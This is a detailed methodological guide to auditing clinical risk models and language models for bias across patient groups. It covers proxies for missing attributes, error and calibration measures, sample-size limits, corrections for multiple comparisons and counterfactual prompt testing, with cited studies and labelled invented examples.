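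Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients, of whom 200 are unhoused, and the codes identify 40 of the unhoused patients and no housed patients. The auditor compares those 40 with the other 4,960. The comparison group wrongly includes the remaining 160 unhoused patients, but they make up only 3.2% of it.

Suppose the readmission model fails to flag 50% of unhoused patients who return and 20% of housed ones, a true gap of 30 points, and that every group returns at the same rate. If the 40 coded patients are typical of unhoused patients, the audit will on average measure miss rates of 50% and 21%, a gap of 29 points, because it counts unhoused patients without a code as housed.

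Missing codes make the result for the small group unreliable. If one patient in ten returns, 20 of the 200 unhoused patients return, but only four of the 40 whose housing status is coded do. Missing one more of those four would change the share of returning patients missed by 25 percentage points.

The 40 coded patients may also be unrepresentative. People with repeated hospital stays are more likely to be coded, and a readmission model that counts earlier visits will flag them most easily. If one in five returning patients is coded, the model could miss 30% of the coded ones and 55% of the uncoded ones and still miss 50% overall.

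| | Coded as unhoused | Everyone else | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 40 | 4,960 | |
| Actually unhoused | 40 | 160 | |
| Returning patients missed, if coded patients are typical | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| Returning patients missed, if coded patients are easier to flag | 30% | 21% | 9 points |

More data would fix the first problem, since ten hospitals would supply 400 coded patients. The second would remain, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of 9 points more precise.

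### Extraction from clinical notes

Doctors and nurses write things in free text that they never code, so a program that reads the notes should find more patients, but it can only find what the staff wrote down. In *Homeless Services Data vs Health Records to Recognize Homelessness*, Pita, McDowell and colleagues (2025) had people read one hospital's charts, including the notes and codes, for adults whom Washington, D.C.'s homeless services knew to be homeless. The readers found no mention of homelessness in 63.6% of emergency visits and 39.2% of admissions.

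Emergency department staff left homelessness out of the chart more often for some groups than for others. They omitted it for 66% of homeless Black patients and 46% of homeless White patients, and for 88% of homeless adults who had children with them, but for 24% of homeless patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. Software that reads notes can't recover what staff didn't record, so an audit that uses notes to find homeless patients will include too few parents and too many psychiatric patients.

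Wang and colleagues tested SODA, a program built on a language model trained on clinical text, on ordinary notes. They compared its output from a year of notes per patient with what the 414 Florida patients reported in the confidential survey. SODA had earlier scored above 0.90 on notes that experts had marked up. The score was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its finds that are true.

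| Need | Patients reporting it | Flagged by SODA | Correctly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money problems | 177 | 58 | 29 (16%) |
| Lack of transportation | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcohol use | 60 | 199 | 33 (55%) |

SODA identified none of the patients with a housing problem, but it was still right for 94.7% of patients because 392 of the 414 had no such problem. The researchers also reviewed 60 needs that SODA had missed and found only four cases where it had clearly overlooked something in the note. Often the patient had given the clinic a different answer, or the record measured something else. The two questionnaires agreed poorly, so some of SODA's apparent errors may also come from faults in the survey.

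Agreement between SODA and the survey was broadly similar by race, sex and age, with two exceptions. SODA identified none of the Black patients who reported being less physically active than their peers, and it was more accurate on social isolation for patients aged 65 and over. These results are weak evidence that SODA works equally well for all groups. Only about 94 of the patients were Black, and the test compared overall agreement, which comes mostly from patients without the need, so a program that detected no housing problems could still score similarly across groups.

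Newer models extract social information from patient notes more accurately. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examined a large language model that looked for 28 kinds of social information in 81 notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time, though agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, a model found at least one social factor for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% using diagnosis codes. It did best on items such as marital status, occupation and smoking, and worse on housing, income and education. Both tests measure only how well a model extracts what is in the note, so they don't account for the patients in Washington whose homelessness nobody recorded.

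### Insurance type

Hospitals nearly always know a patient's insurer because they need to bill it. Auditors use Medicaid as a proxy for low income, and among older patients they can use "dual eligibility", meaning enrollment in both Medicaid and Medicare. In the data from Chatterjee and colleagues, 18% of patients had both, about eight times the share with a social code.

Insurance is a poor proxy for anything narrower than income. Of the 1,145 homeless patients in the Washington study, 41% had Medicaid, 30% had a local program for low-income residents, 20% had no insurance, and 15% had Medicare, with a few having more than one kind. An audit that compared Medicaid patients with everyone else would put 59% of these homeless patients in the better-off group. Grouping patients who have the local program or no insurance with the Medicaid patients would help, and the auditor would only have to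 check which programs exist in the hospital's area.

### Area measures

An auditor can use a patient's address to look up the average circumstances of the patient's neighbors. The Area Deprivation Index can rank neighborhoods within a state or across the whole country, and a neighborhood in a poor state can be ordinary by state standards but badly deprived by national ones. The Social Vulnerability Index of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combines 16 census variables into a score from 0 to 1. One of its four parts measures the share of residents from racial and ethnic minorities, so auditors who want a proxy for poverty should use only the socioeconomic part to avoid comparing patients partly by race.

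Area data are available for nearly all patients. Kukhareva and colleagues found the vulnerability index for about 99% of patients in most racial groups and 95% of American Indian patients. But area data can misrepresent individuals, because many poor people live in better-off areas and many people in deprived areas aren't poor. Chatterjee and colleagues still recommend area data over diagnosis codes, but note that such measures match individual circumstances best in cities.

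### Worked example: a deprived area as a proxy for poverty

This example again has 5,000 patients, of whom 800 are poor. An area measure flags 1,000 patients as living in deprived areas, and 400 of them are poor. The other 400 poor patients are among the 4,000 who live elsewhere. The model misses 35% of returning patients who are poor and 20% of those who are not, a true gap of 15 percentage points. As before, the same share of each group returns.

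| | Deprived areas | Other areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Poor patients | 400 (40%) | 400 (10%) |
| Returning patients missed | 26% | 21.5% |

The audit finds a gap of 4.5 points. The share of poor patients differs by only 30 percentage points between the two groups, so only 30% of the true 15-point gap shows up (15 × 0.3 = 4.5). A hospital that tolerates gaps of up to 5 points would pass the model, even though it performs 15 points worse for poor patients.

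An auditor who knows the two shares, for instance from a short survey of patients in both kinds of area, can recover the 15 points by dividing 4.5 by 0.3. The division also more than triples the chance error, so the estimate needs a large sample.

All this holds only if the model's errors depend on income and nothing else about the place. Suppose deprived areas also have few pharmacies, and this makes the model miss an extra 10% of returning patients there, rich and poor alike. The audit would show a gap of 14.5 points. Ten of those points come from the area, even though the total is very close to the right answer for income. Reporting the result as a gap between areas is safer because it is correct in either case.

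### Race imputed from surname and address

When race is missing, researchers often estimate it from the patient's surname and address. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), came out of health research. It uses census tables of how each surname's holders divide by race, and of where each racial group lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

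P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is the race, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all racial groups. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of race r, and P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in that area.

Suppose that 60% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. A woman with that surname lives in a suburb that is home to one in every 100,000 Black Americans and five in every 100,000 White Americans. The method multiplies the surname and suburb figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for White. Her estimated chance of being Black is therefore 0.6 / 2.6, or 23%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will count her as White even if she is Black.

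BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives who share a name and live near each other break that assumption. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites high overall concordance, 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups. This means that in at least 93% of random pairs of one group member and one non-member, the method gives the member a higher probability of belonging to the group. But concordance measures ranking, and an audit that sorts people into groups depends on how many are misclassified.

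The rate of those mistakes varies with income. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest. A large language model given the same kind of records showed no such trend. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) attributes much of the link with income to surnames missing from the census tables, and reduces it with a model that estimates race from the name itself.

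Marriage causes another error in imputing race from surnames. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) checked a version of this method that also uses first names against the race that voters in six southern states had reported.

| Voters | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
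| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Many women take their husband's surname, so race imputed from surnames can be wrong when the husband is of another race. Excluding women who shared a surname with a partner of another race cut the gap between the sexes from 9.6 to 4.9 points among Asian voters and from 6.8 to 4.0 points among Hispanic voters. The rest of the gap is unexplained. An audit that relies on imputed race will therefore be less reliable for Asian women than for Asian men.

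The method is close to useless for small groups. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the surname tables merge Asians with Pacific Islanders, so most imputations can't separate them. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by imputation and other means misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

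Misclassification usually shrinks a gap because each imputed group includes patients who belong to another, as in the deprivation example. Xin and colleagues show that it can also widen one. If BISG classifies Black patients in rich areas as White, those left in the Black group live in poorer areas on average. A model that performs badly in poor areas will then appear to have a wider racial gap than it has. An auditor can check whether misclassification shrinks or widens the gap by measuring it with reported race and with imputed race among patients who have both.

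A column labeled just "race" can also contain imputed values. The Medicare race field that Chatterjee and colleagues used relies partly on an algorithm to identify Asian and Hispanic patients. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, an insurer had a reported race for 19% of the members studied, and race was imputed for the other 81%.

### When nobody may link the data

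Sometimes the attributes exist but the auditor can't get them. Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026), in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, trained language models to find 12 conditions of old age, such as falls, delirium and frailty, in 2,040 discharge summaries from hospitals around Edinburgh. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.897 when labeling whole documents. The researchers wanted to know whether it worked equally well for different patients. It might not, because staff may describe a fall or confusion differently depending on the patient's background.

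The organizations that control the data did not allow the researchers to link patient identifiers to the summaries, because someone might be identified. Without that link, the researchers could not make any comparison by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, language, disability or residence in a care home. They also could not keep all of one patient's summaries together in either the training data or the test data, so the overall score may be somewhat too high.

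Even where the law permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, a data controller can still refuse. The controller's worry is legitimate, since a summary that mentions a rare condition, an age and a small ethnic group could identify one person. But auditors don't need to see names. For Ouyang and colleagues' study, the Census Bureau matched the patients and replaced their names and addresses with an anonymous key before letting the researchers work on the files inside its own systems. A hospital could do the same on a smaller scale by attaching an age band and a deprivation rank to each summary before the auditor sees it. It could also run the comparison itself and release only the error counts for groups large enough to prevent anyone from being identified. Auditors should ask for this when they apply for the data, because they may not be able to later. Guellil and colleagues' project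 had lost its funding and its access by the time they revised the paper.

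## Measuring gaps in a risk model's errors

Once patients are sorted into categories, the auditor counts the model's errors in each category and compares the results. A model that looks fair under one way of counting errors often looks unfair under another.

### The measures

A risk model usually gives each patient a probability, and the hospital flags everyone above a cut-off. The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) describe how well the flags match what happened:

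TPR = flagged patients who had the outcome ÷ all patients who had the outcome

FPR = flagged patients who did not have the outcome ÷ all patients who did not have it

The missed-case rate is 1 − TPR. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion of equalized odds, which requires both rates to be the same in every group. Real models rarely meet it exactly, so auditors report the equalized odds difference (EOD), the larger of the two gaps between groups a and b:

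EOD = max(|TPRₐ − TPR_b|, |FPRₐ − FPR_b|)

Calibration within groups is a different criterion. It concerns the probability itself and requires that, among patients in any group whom the model gives a 20% risk, 20% go on to have the outcome. In symbols, with Y = 1 for patients who had the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Auditors usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort patients into about ten bins by score, take the difference between the predicted and observed rates in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of patients.

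In the invented example below, a readmission model gives every patient a score of either 10% or 60%, and the hospital flags those who score 60%.

| | Stable housing | Unstable housing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and returned | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged but did not return | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged but returned | 90 | 60 |
| Not flagged and did not return | 810 | 540 |
| TPR | 60 of 150 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
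| FPR | 40 of 850 (4.7%) | 160 of 700 (22.9%) |
| Return rate among patients scored 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Return rate among patients scored 10% | 90 of 900 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |

The two groups' true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points and their false positive rates by 18.2. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these gaps, 40 points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

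### Why the criteria conflict

The two results differ because patients without stable housing return twice as often (30% against 15%). A calibrated model has to give more of them the high score, so it correctly flags more of those who return and wrongly flags more of those who don't.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this conflict is general. Suppose patients who have the outcome get the same average score, x, in both groups, and patients who don't have it get the same average score, y. In a group where a share p has the outcome, the average score is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration requires this average to equal p, which rearranges to:

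y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The only exception is a model that gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. So at least one of the criteria fails unless the outcome rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

An auditor who insists on equal error rates can leave patients worse off. The hospital in the example could equalize the TPR at 40% by withdrawing the flag from half of the flagged patients in unstable housing. That would take support away from 120 people who will return, without helping anyone in stable housing.

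The conflict also appears in working systems. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Among models that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age groups and −0.64 for race. They also tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's audit from another site, even if it accepts the vendor's choice of measure.

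### Choosing the measure by the decision

A model can rarely satisfy every criterion, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which failure matters most. Roy and colleagues base this choice on the harm each type of error causes.

| Model | Main use of the score | Measure to compare first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readmission | Deciding who gets support after discharge | Missed-case rate |
| Sepsis alert | Calling staff to the bedside | Missed-case rate at a fixed alarm rate |
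| Death in hospital | Informing decisions and talks with families | Calibration within groups |

One study found that survival in septic shock fell by about 7.6% with each hour's delay in effective treatment. The alarm rate has to be held constant because any model can avoid missing patients by sounding an alarm constantly, which nurses soon learn to ignore. Epic's sepsis model both missed many patients and raised too many alarms. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 test by outside researchers on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model.

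A doctor who tells a family that a patient has a 70% chance of dying relies on the number itself, so it has to be accurate for similar patients. The expected calibration error is an average, so it may hide a large error at high predicted risks, where such conversations happen. In Roy and colleagues' artificial data, the error in the worst bin was on average about five times the expected calibration error. An audit of a mortality model should report both errors.

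The same type of error can also mean different things in different tasks. In most of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a false negative was a missed disease, so they compared false negative rates. In the "no finding" task, a false positive meant the model had declared a sick patient healthy, so they compared false positive rates instead. The EOD combines both types of error, so readers who see only "EOD = 40 points" can't tell whether the model missed sick patients in a group or flagged too many healthy ones. Auditors should always report the two rates beside it.

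### A score that predicted cost

Every measure described so far compares the model's predictions with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for what the hospital cares about, the model can pass the audit and still serve patients badly.

The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for programs offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

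The study compared the risk scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than White patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of those identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

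The gap came from the outcome that the developers chose to predict, which was a patient's medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input to the model. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But a Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how sick Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to access, distrust and doctors' behavior all contribute to the difference in costs.

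To test the explanation, the team trained three new models on the same data, each predicting a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total costs, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome mattered. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It also worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

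Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-audited a synthetic dataset that the 2019 team released. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction nearly matched the observed average (1.35 conditions against 1.36), but predictions were 0.78 too low for the sickest third and too high for everyone else. Black patients were more likely to be in that third (49% against 33% of White patients), and within it the score underestimated their conditions by 0.61 more than it did for White patients. Correcting the prediction for all very sick patients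 would therefore close only part of the racial gap. These figures describe the synthetic records, not the original patients.

Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit that compares predictions with a recorded outcome can't detect bias in that outcome. Detecting it was possible here only because the records also contained a better measure of need. An auditor should therefore first check what the model was trained to predict, then look for a second outcome closer to the patient's health. For a readmission model, this might be deaths at home or visits to other hospitals.

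### A wide audit on real records

Davoudi and colleagues are among the few researchers who have tested a model on real patients for more than a handful of attributes. Their model predicted which of 14,263 orthopedic patients in Florida would have high pain (an average above 4 on a scale of 0 to 10) the day after surgery. A hospital could use such predictions to plan stronger local anesthesia. About 61% of patients had high pain, and the model was right for 67%.

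The researchers divided each group's error rates by those of a reference group and counted a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as bias. These limits are based on the "80% rule" from hiring. Ratios outside them are in bold.

| Comparison | Had high pain | TPR ratio | FPR ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 40–64 vs under 40 | 71% vs 81% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Aged 65 and over vs under 40 | 46% vs 81% | **0.52** | **0.29** |
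| Non-White vs White | 68% vs 60% | 1.13 | **1.36** |
| Women vs men | 61% vs 61% | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Limited vs adequate health literacy | 62% vs 61% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Middle vs least deprived third of areas | 61% vs 53% | 1.23 | **1.37** |
| Most vs least deprived third of areas | 68% vs 53% | **1.32** | **1.76** |
| Non-English vs English speakers | 52% vs 61% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Public vs private insurance | 82% vs 61% | 1.14 | **1.45** |
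| Medicare vs private insurance | 51% vs 61% | **0.73** | **0.50** |

Davoudi and colleagues concluded that the model was biased by age, race, area deprivation and insurance, but not by sex, language or health literacy. An audit that covered only race, sex and age would have missed the gaps by deprivation and insurance.

In every comparison with a bold ratio, the groups also differed in how often they had high pain. As in the housing example, groups where high pain was more common had higher true and false positive rates. Even a perfectly calibrated model would produce this pattern, so the ratios alone don't show that the model treats anyone's data wrongly, but they do show which groups bear which errors. The model missed about 9% of high-pain patients from the most deprived areas and 31% from the least deprived. It raised false alarms for about 69% of low-pain patients from the most deprived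 areas and 39% of those from the least deprived.

The model missed none of the high-pain patients under 40 because it predicted high pain for practically everyone in that age group, and it was wrong about all the others. Missing 48% of older high-pain patients looks terrible by comparison, but it is a serious failure in any case, because these patients might go without the anesthesia they need.

The 80% rule works poorly for medicine, and the researchers say the field needs a better threshold. Suppose a model catches 95% of cases in one group and 77% in another. The ratio of the two rates is 0.81, so the model passes, even though it misses 5% of patients in the first group and 23% in the second.

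The finding on language is also weaker than it looks. The cohort included only 229 patients who didn't speak English, and 109 of them had low pain. Even if all 109 counted toward the test, chance could put their FPR ratio between about 0.66 and 1.02, so the data don't rule out a ratio below 0.8.

The team retrained the model with different weights for patients from different groups. This reduced the gaps by deprivation but increased the gaps by race, and weighting by language raised the TPR ratio for non-English speakers from 0.91 to 1.35. Because reducing one gap can widen another, an auditor has to test every attribute again after a repair.

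### How many patients an audit needs

The language result illustrates the most common weakness of subgroup audits, which is small sample size. Even if the hospital in the earlier coding example could identify all 200 of its unhoused patients, only one in ten would return, so the TPR would be calculated from only 20 people.

Suppose the model flagged 12 of those 20, a TPR of 60%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

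1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20) = 0.21

The model's actual true positive rate (TPR) could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. The false positive rate is much more certain because it is calculated from the 180 patients who did not return. If the model flagged 10% of them, the interval would extend only about 4 points either side. To estimate the TPR to within 5 points, the auditor would need about 370 unhoused patients who returned, or 3,700 unhoused patients in all.

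It is better to work this out before the audit than after it. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true gap that a test would reliably find, which usually means 80% of the time. Roy and colleagues use this formula:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n⁺)

In the formula, n⁺ is the number of patients with the outcome in the smallest category, and p is the rate being compared. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.6 and n⁺ = 20, the MDE is 43 points. The factor of 2 applies when both groups are equally small. If the comparison group is much larger, as housed patients would be, the auditor can drop the 2, and the MDE falls to 31 points.

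So a model could miss 20% of housed patients who return and 45% of unhoused ones, and this audit would probably not find the difference significant. The hospital could pool several years of discharges or combine its data with other hospitals' data. Some groups, such as those defined by several attributes at once, would still be too small, and for these the hospital can only report that the test had little power to detect a difference.

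### What KAISEN found about audits

To test how far an audit procedure can be trusted, Roy and colleagues needed data where the right answer is known. For KAISEN, they generated patients for 16 disease tasks, including diabetes, sepsis and readmission, with 12,000 in each artificial cohort. They left all 15 attributes out of the models' inputs and built in gaps through clinical variables that differed between groups. The table shows averages over the 16 tasks for six of the attributes.

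| Attribute | EOD (points) | Positive cases in smallest category | MDE (points) | Tasks with a significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area deprivation | 54 | 7 | 67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security but was significant less often, because the smallest race category contained only about nine positive cases. Across all 15 attributes, gap size correlated only moderately with how often the gap was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its MDE raised the correlation to 0.78. The age gap was never significant, but its MDE was 33 points, so this result is little evidence that the model was fair to all ages.

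The MDE is more useful for planning than for judging a finished result. The disability gap was statistically significant in every task even though it was little more than half its MDE. One likely reason is that the formula counts only positive cases in the smallest category, while the test also uses false positives, for which there are more data.

KAISEN also includes a diagnostic meant to explain a gap. The auditor names the columns that may act as proxies for a disadvantaged group, such as those that reflect poor access to care. The program replaces that group's values in these columns with typical values from a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. A large change suggests that the model relies too heavily on the proxies. A second check looks for signs that the recorded outcomes are unreliable.

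When given the right proxy columns, the diagnostic identified the cause in all 144 test cases. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model did rely on proxies, and it missed that reliance every time. In 36 cases it reported no material disparity, and in the other 12 it wrongly attributed the disparity to the outcome data. Nothing in its output indicated that these results were wrong. An auditor who uses such a tool should list the proxy columns in advance, justify each one, and print the list beside the result.

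The researchers also compared two corrections. Using a separate cut-off for each insurance group reduced the EOD in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the probabilities for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but reduced the EOD in only 19, so better calibration did not reliably mean more equal error rates.

Because the patients are invented, none of these gaps is evidence of real disparities. The gap for area deprivation was much larger than the gap for sex because the researchers built the data that way, and a hospital that dropped sex from its list because of this result would be making a mistake.

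### Correcting for many comparisons

The more attributes an audit tests, the more likely it is to find a significant gap by chance, so the auditor has to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. The two common methods for doing this start from the p-value of each gap, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference.

Suppose the nine attributes in the readmission audit give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.015, 0.04, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. Five are below the usual limit of 0.05.

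The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Bellibatlu and colleagues use, limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 9, the next with 0.05 ÷ 8 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here the third p-value, 0.008, exceeds its threshold of 0.0071, so two gaps are significant.

Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports. The auditor finds the last p-value in the ordered list that is no larger than its position × 0.05 ÷ 9, then counts that gap and all those before it as significant. Here that is the fourth p-value (0.015, against a limit of 0.022), so four gaps count as significant.

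The choice between the Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm–Bonferroni corrections depends on what the hospital will do with a flagged gap. If it will only investigate further, Benjamini–Hochberg is better, since a false alarm takes some staff time while a missed gap may harm patients for years. Holm–Bonferroni is better if the hospital would withdraw the model because of the finding. With either method, the auditor must count every planned comparison, including those that showed no gap.

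Correcting for multiple tests makes gaps in small groups harder to detect. If the auditor divides the 5% false-positive limit equally among nine tests, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for the unhoused patients rises from 31 points to about 40. Auditors therefore have good reason to leave out attributes with no plausible route to harm.

### Wording a null result

A test that could detect only very large gaps doesn't justify the conclusion that "the audit found no bias against unhoused patients." Modenesi and colleagues separate three situations that this conclusion would blur. In one, a group is too small to test, so they report it as "untested" and never merge it with another group to force a result. They require at least 100 patients in each group compared, with at least ten expected to have the outcome and at least ten expected not to. The 200 unhoused patients would meet this rule,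 so a group can meet it and still get a weak test.

When a group is large enough to test, the confidence interval shows whether the data rule out a gap of a given size or leave the question open. Modenesi and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons by widening their intervals so that all of them hold at once. In an audit of a model that predicts death in intensive care, they ruled out average racial gaps above 5 percentage points for the groups that included 97.6% of the Black patients' stays. They could not test the gap between Hispanic and White patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in about four hospitals.

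Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly allow three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. An auditor can apply them to an error gap by fixing a tolerance in advance, say 10 points. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the readmission model missed 8 of the 20 unhoused patients who returned (40%) and 96 of 480 housed ones (20%). Before any correction for multiple tests, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 42 points. The auditor could write:

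The model missed 40% of returning unhoused patients and 20% of returning housed patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 20 unhoused patients returned. The result is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 42 points.

A gap of 2 points between men and women, with 500 returning patients in each group, would have an interval from −3 to 7 points. The auditor could then write that the model passed and that the data rule out a gap of more than 7 points.

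## Testing a language model by changing the patient's description

A counterfactual audit can cover groups that are rare or missing in patient records, because the auditor writes the patient's description. But language models generate words partly at random, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the patient.

### The steps

1. Write a medical case that mentions none of the attributes.
2. Make copies that each add one category and change nothing else.
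3. Run every copy several times, with the settings the hospital will use.
4. Measure the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer when the auditor reruns the same prompt unchanged.
5. Compare each copy with the neutral version of the same case.
6. Correct the results for the number of comparisons.

The case has to require the model to make a judgment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit by Richard Young and Alice Matthews, began with a pilot whose cases included the patient's own pain score. When the researchers asked four models to rate the pain, two repeated the patient's score every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied score can't vary with race, so the pilot would have made almost any model look unbiased. The researchers then replaced the score with descriptions of behavior, such as pacing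 the room or guarding an injured leg.

Including the opposite of each category, such as "has a stable home" beside "homeless", helps show whether the model is reacting to homelessness or to any mention of housing. Testing several categories at once takes a different design, which the section "Testing combinations of attributes" covers.

The number of runs varies widely between audits. Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 32 versions of each of 19 cases 25 times on each of three models, which gave 45,600 answers. Turning off a model's randomness setting does not reliably replace repeated runs. The pain audit cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models configured to give the same answer every time.

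An auditor also can't rely on a noise floor measured in another study, because it varies by model and by question. The pain audit also cites FairMedAgent, a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues of AI agents that make clinical decisions. One agent changed its answer in 2.2% of reruns when the question was whether to move a patient to intensive care, and in 17.9% when it was how cautious to be with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

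Running one case five times gives a more precise estimate for that case but no information about other cases, so the auditor should average the runs and count each case once. With only six cases, the strongest possible result is that all six differ in the same direction, which happens by chance with probability 2 ÷ 2⁶ = 0.031. The strictest threshold in a Holm correction for seven comparisons is 0.05 ÷ 7 = 0.007, so no result from six cases could meet it.

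### Changed answers and one-sided changes

Suppose an auditor gives a chatbot 500 emergency cases and asks whether each patient needs a mental health assessment. The figures are invented.

| Change to the neutral prompt | Answers that changed | Changed to "yes" | Changed to "no" | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (rerun) | 40 (8.0%) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| "Unemployed" | 42 (8.4%) | 22 | 20 | +0.4 points |
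| "Female" | 70 (14.0%) | 37 | 33 | +0.8 points |
| "Unhoused" | 70 (14.0%) | 55 | 15 | +8.0 points |

Without the rerun, the auditor might report that the word "unemployed" changed 42 patients' care, even though the model would have changed about 40 of those answers anyway. Only "unhoused" shifted the answers in one direction. "Female" changed more answers than a rerun did, but almost equally in both directions, so women as a group gained about as many assessments as they lost.

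The flip rate is the share of answers that change. Random variation always raises it, so the auditor has to compare it with the noise floor to interpret it. Random variation also makes the net change less precise, but doesn't shift it in a particular direction. An audit should report both measures, because a model can give many individual women different advice than it would if they were described as men, while its averages for women and men stay equal.

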